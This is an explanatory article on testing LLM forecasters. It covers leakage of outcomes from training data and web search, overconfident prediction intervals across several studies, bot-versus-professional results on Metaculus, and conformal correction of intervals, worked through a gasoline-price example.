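Testing a model on past prices gives hundreds of outcomes immediately, but the model may have read about them in training. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, measured this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including oil prices, inflation and the share prices of large companies. Models chose from three or four values for each fact, so guessing would score about 27%. The researchers excluded numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value.

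GPT-5 got 76% of the facts right but labeled only 38% as known. It was right on 61% of the facts it labeled as unknown. When the prompt told it to answer as of a date before the outcome, it labeled the outcome as already known in 1% of cases instead of 39%, but its accuracy hardly changed. A researcher who used such a prompt to test forecasts would have mistaken recall of the outcomes for forecasting skill.

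A vendor's stated training cutoff isn't a reliable boundary. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. Using the stated date would have been safe in this case, but a researcher would have discarded more than two years of usable outcomes.

Partial memory can distort scores almost as much as full memory. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a contaminated forecast as a mixture of an honest forecast and the true result, with weight w on the result. This reduces the squared error by a fraction w(2 − w), which is 75% when w is one half. In the gasoline forecast, the honest probability of a price above $4.00 was 39%, giving a squared error of 0.37. A forecast halfway between that and the true result would have been 69%, with a squared error of 0.09.

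Zhang and Stadie prove that comparing scores before and after the cutoff, the usual check for leaks, can't separate leakage from legitimate knowledge, because models also have more information about the period just before their cutoff. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, a difference the usual check would have wrongly flagged as leakage.

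One of their remedies is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, because without leakage the model's knowledge should become outdated gradually. Another is to compare the model with an older one that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the newer model's average squared error rises from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the older model's rises from 0.21 to 0.23 over the same questions. The older model's increase of 0.02 estimates the effect of timing, so the remaining 0.03 of the newer model's increase is attributed to leakage. This comparison works only if timing affects both models equally. A weak older model may be too inaccurate for timing to matter much, and the estimate of leakage would then be too high.

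Web search can leak outcomes even if the model knows nothing about them. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) shows that searches limited to pages from before a question opened can return pages updated later. The ranking of results can also leak information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020. One result was an article on how the Electoral College works, which is relevant to that query only because of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

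The safest test uses outcomes that nobody knows at the time of the forecast, as in the Metaculus tournaments. An easier alternative uses existing true values that nobody has published.

### Estimates worth about five observations

Renda and colleagues took the second route in *OPENESTIMATE*. They computed 178 statistics from three datasets: 43 on US jobs from Glassdoor, 61 on company finance from PitchBook and 74 from the US health survey NHANES. Most were for groups defined by randomly chosen conditions. Models gave a distribution for each statistic without searching the web.

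As a baseline, the researchers drew five random records from the group in question, such as five patients, and calculated a distribution from those alone. The table shows each model's CRPS divided by the baseline's, so values below 1 mean the model did better.

| Model | Glassdoor | NHANES | PitchBook |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.42 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| o3-mini | 3.17 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.50 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
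| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 1.86 | 1.10 |
| Llama 70B | 4.56 | 2.76 | 1.13 |

The ratios depend on how much individual records vary. The average of five records has a standard error equal to 45% of the standard deviation between records. Funding varies enormously between companies, so five of them give a poor estimate of the average, and a ratio near 1 for PitchBook is probably not hard to achieve. Salaries vary less, so the baseline is harder to beat.

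Renda and colleagues summarise the models' distributions as worth about five observations. The mean of o4-mini's distribution was closer to the truth than an estimate from five records for 37% of the Glassdoor statistics, 51% of the PitchBook statistics and 74% of the NHANES statistics. When the comparison was with an estimate from 30 records, the Glassdoor figure fell to 9%. The distributions were more useful when combined with data. Starting from o4-mini's distribution and adding five records gave a better estimate than the five records alone in about 70% of cases in every dataset.

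The stated spread did not predict the size of the error well. Within a model's answers, wider distributions tended to have larger errors for the health statistics, but not reliably for the other two datasets. For PitchBook, even the best models needed an interval of about three standard deviations on each side to include 80% of the true values, while a calibrated normal distribution needs 1.28. Models also tended to guess too high.

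The answer format, temperature, reasoning effort and system prompt made no important difference for o4-mini and GPT-4o, so rewording the request would not have fixed overly narrow intervals.

### Intervals that miss too often

*LLMs are Overconfident* tested intervals on order-of-magnitude questions from the Science Olympiad, a US school competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). Three small commercial models gave 99% intervals that contained the right power of ten only 65% of the time on average. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly improved coverage. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at a stated 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

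Intervals computed from the same model's token probabilities had better coverage (85%, 89% and 90%) but were wider. Their interval score was better than that of the stated intervals at 95% and 99% but worse at 90%, where the extra width outweighed the reduction in penalties for misses.

The study suggests that a model has access to only part of its distribution each time it answers. If that part contains a fraction β of the total probability, a 99% interval within it covers only 0.99β of the whole distribution. With β = 0.65, the 90%, 95% and 99% intervals would cover 59%, 62% and 64%, close to GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage.

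The hypothesis also implies a remedy that doesn't require knowing β. If the visible part begins at a random level I, spread evenly between 0 and 1 − β, then the model's stated 5% quantile is really at level I + 0.05β. A researcher can ask many times and take the 5% quantile of all the lower bounds. At that point I is 0.05(1 − β), so the true level is 0.05(1 − β) + 0.05β = 0.05 for any β.

This requires different sessions to draw on different parts. If a model gives the same narrow interval every time, there is nothing to recover. A simpler possible explanation for the flat coverage is that the model uses a habitual width regardless of the requested percentage.

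The worst coverage comes from *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), which asked eleven models 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

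More reasoning didn't consistently help. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium effort, but there was no trend across the nine reasoning models. Some models looked better at low effort only because they answered fewer and easier questions. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner used up its token budget and gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions.

The wording of the questions may explain some of the extreme overconfidence. One example asked for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". In statistics, that term usually describes a survey's sampling error, which is about 4 percentage points either way for a share of 40% among 500 people. A model that gave this margin would have been reporting the survey's precision rather than its own uncertainty. *OPENESTIMATE* warned models against a similar confusion.

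*QuantSightBench* is closer to the gasoline forecast, since its questions resolved after the models' training data ended and the models could search for news. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90% intervals had the highest coverage, 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is under 2 points, too small to explain these shortfalls from 90%.

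Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company. Naming the 90% level in the prompt raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 68% to 75%. Unlike in Hobor's experiment, more reasoning often helped. For example, it raised Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%. Reasoning may be more useful when there is evidence to work through than when the model lacks a fact. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, as with gasoline prices in dollars, but below 65% for most when it was over 100,000.

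Predictions of dates show the same problem. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 was relatively well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but it and every other model tested were overconfident about when something would happen. Dedicated time-series models do much better on ordinary data series. The two intervals tested for *$t_0$* (2026) contained the outcome only 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points less often than they should have. That model was trained on numerical series, where every step provides another outcome to learn from.

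### Bots against professional forecasters

The Metaculus results look much more favourable. In spring 2026, a team of ten bots beat ten professional forecasters on 21 numerical questions with continuous answers, averaging a score of 3.47. In the second quarter of 2025, a bot team had scored −23.2 on 21 numerical questions. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, a team would score 3.47 by giving 51.8% when the professionals gave 50%, and −23.2 by giving 39.6%.

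Metaculus gave no confidence interval for the numerical questions because there were too few of them and the scores weren't normally distributed. The interval for all 99 questions in 2026 allows a rough estimate of the margin of error. If numerical scores vary as much as the others, the margin for the 21 numerical questions is about 8 points, so the bots' lead could easily be luck. The same calculation for 2025 gives a margin of about 19 points. The improvement of almost 27 points between the tournaments is larger than chance would usually produce, although these estimates assume normally distributed scores.

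Newer models partly explain the improvement. Nine of the ten highest-ranked bot makers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4. But newer models can't explain the whole contrast with the results of Hobor and colleagues, who tested the only slightly older GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The prompts also changed. Three of the ten bots on the 2025 team used Metaculus's standard prompt, which Metaculus says did not mention the question's upper and lower limits. A later version of the prompt handled these limits better.

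News search gives a bot last month's price and recent events, which help far more with forecasting gasoline prices than with estimating an unpublished health statistic. In a small experiment by Hobor and colleagues, web search worsened the estimates of models that were already accurate, and Claude Sonnet's typical error more than doubled. In the tournament, search services mostly made no clear difference for bots that used DeepSeek-R1, and even the bot without research wasn't clearly worse than the one with the standard news service. So it's hard to say how much of the bots' success came from search.

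Combining forecasts probably helped more. Metaculus averaged the ten bots' probabilities, so disagreement among the bots could have given the team's forecast about the right spread even if each bot was overconfident. The models in Hobor's experiment and in *QuantSightBench* each answered alone.

The tournament also doesn't test calibration directly, because bots can beat professionals with miscalibrated intervals if the professionals' intervals are miscalibrated too. Metaculus reports no coverage for either team. Its software rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so bots avoid the penalty for their worst mistakes. The professionals had three days to forecast, and the bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period, so the bots may have had slightly fresher news.

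The strong result fits other evidence about forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, the best systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. However, that comparison extrapolates from human forecasts last collected in 2024. The *QuantSightBench* results are a better guide to a single model's 90% intervals. Until the delivery firm has its own record, it should expect such intervals to contain about three quarters of outcomes. If the errors are normally distributed, intervals with 75% coverage need to be 43% wider to reach 90%.

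### Widening intervals by past errors

Conformal correction uses past errors to calculate how much wider the next interval should be. For each of n past intervals, from L_i to U_i, with an outcome y_i, the score is

s_i = max(L_i − y_i, y_i − U_i).

Each score is the distance by which the outcome missed the interval, or a negative number if the outcome fell inside. When the scores are sorted from smallest to largest, q is the score at position k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The corrected interval runs from L − q to U + q.

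Suppose the firm has 19 past monthly forecasts with 90% intervals. The price fell inside 15 of them and outside the other four by 2, 6, 9 and 15 cents. Here k = 0.9 × 20 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest score, 9 cents. The April interval widens from $3.50–$4.40 to $3.41–$4.49. If the past intervals had been too wide, q would have been negative and the interval would have shrunk.

The correction could change the firm's decision. Fitting a lognormal curve to the wider interval, with the same median of $3.92, raises the chance of a price above $4.25 from 12% to 17%. The cap's expected payout rises from about $1,900 to $3,300, which is more than its $3,000 cost, so the firm should now buy it. The actual price was $4.103, so the cap would have paid nothing, but that doesn't make buying it a mistake, because the firm had to decide before the price was known.

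If the next score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th when added to the 19 past scores, it has an 18 in 20 chance of being one of the 18 smallest, in which case the corrected interval contains the price. This guarantee doesn't require the model to be calibrated or the errors to be normal, but it does require at least 9 past outcomes for a 90% interval and at least 99 for a 99% interval.

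In *LLMs are Overconfident*, this method raised the coverage of the 99% intervals to about 99% and cut the average interval score by 59%. Hobor and colleagues also got coverage close to the intended 95% in most cases. Because their questions had very different scales, they divided each error by the width of the stated interval, then set the new interval to the estimate plus or minus q times that width. They found that q was typically between 2 and 5 and describe this as making the intervals two to five times as wide. But their formula makes each interval 2q times as wide, so the increase was actually four to ten times. At a price of $4.00, intervals that wide would rarely help anyone decide about a price cap.

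Dividing by the width suits a model whose intervals are always too narrow by the same factor, while adding a fixed number of cents suits one whose errors don't depend on the stated width. Neither version adds information about which months are risky. Both move the two ends outward by the same amount unless the researcher calculates a separate q for each end. Separate values would have been better for GPT-4o's stock-return intervals, since only their upper ends were wrong. If a model's estimates are consistently too low, shifting the interval makes more sense than widening it. In Hobor's experiment, the models' median estimate for the health percentages was 18%, while the true median was 40%.

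### When conditions change

The rank argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the past and new scores are equally likely in any order. This was reasonable in *LLMs are Overconfident*, where the calibration and test questions came from the same collection, but the order of monthly prices matters. Suppose the firm learns its correction in a calm period, when forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 cents, and gets intervals of ±16 cents. If the errors double after a refinery closure and the intervals stay the same, coverage falls from 90% to about 59%.

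Even if exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to average coverage over all outcomes, so coverage can still be poor in volatile months. Corrected intervals can also be too wide. In *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026), conformal intervals meant to contain 90% of values contained 98% to 99% on one system's test set, but 89% to 92% on new simulations of the same system.

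One response is to keep adjusting the correction as outcomes arrive. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) does this for temperature and other weather forecasts, aiming to bring average coverage closer to the target over time. A simple rule for gasoline would add 4.5 cents to each end of the interval after a miss and subtract half a cent after a hit, which keeps the width steady when one outcome in ten misses. But the correction can adapt only after enough misses have occurred to reveal the change, which might take half a year for a monthly price.

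A running record helps to detect such failures. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* calculates coverage over moving windows of 100 forecasts and measures how far each window's coverage is from the target, which shows periods of poor coverage that an overall average can hide. Collecting 100 forecasts is practical with hourly data but would take more than eight years with a monthly price. The firm could use weekly prices or several fuels instead, provided that their forecast errors behave like those for the national monthly average.

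Changes to the forecaster matter as much as changes in the market. Past scores apply to one combination of model, prompt, search tool and method of combining answers, so when a vendor replaces the model, the old width correction may be too large or too small. The firm should save the evidence and prompts from its past forecasts so that it can rerun them with the new model, using only forecasts of prices published after that model's training data ended.
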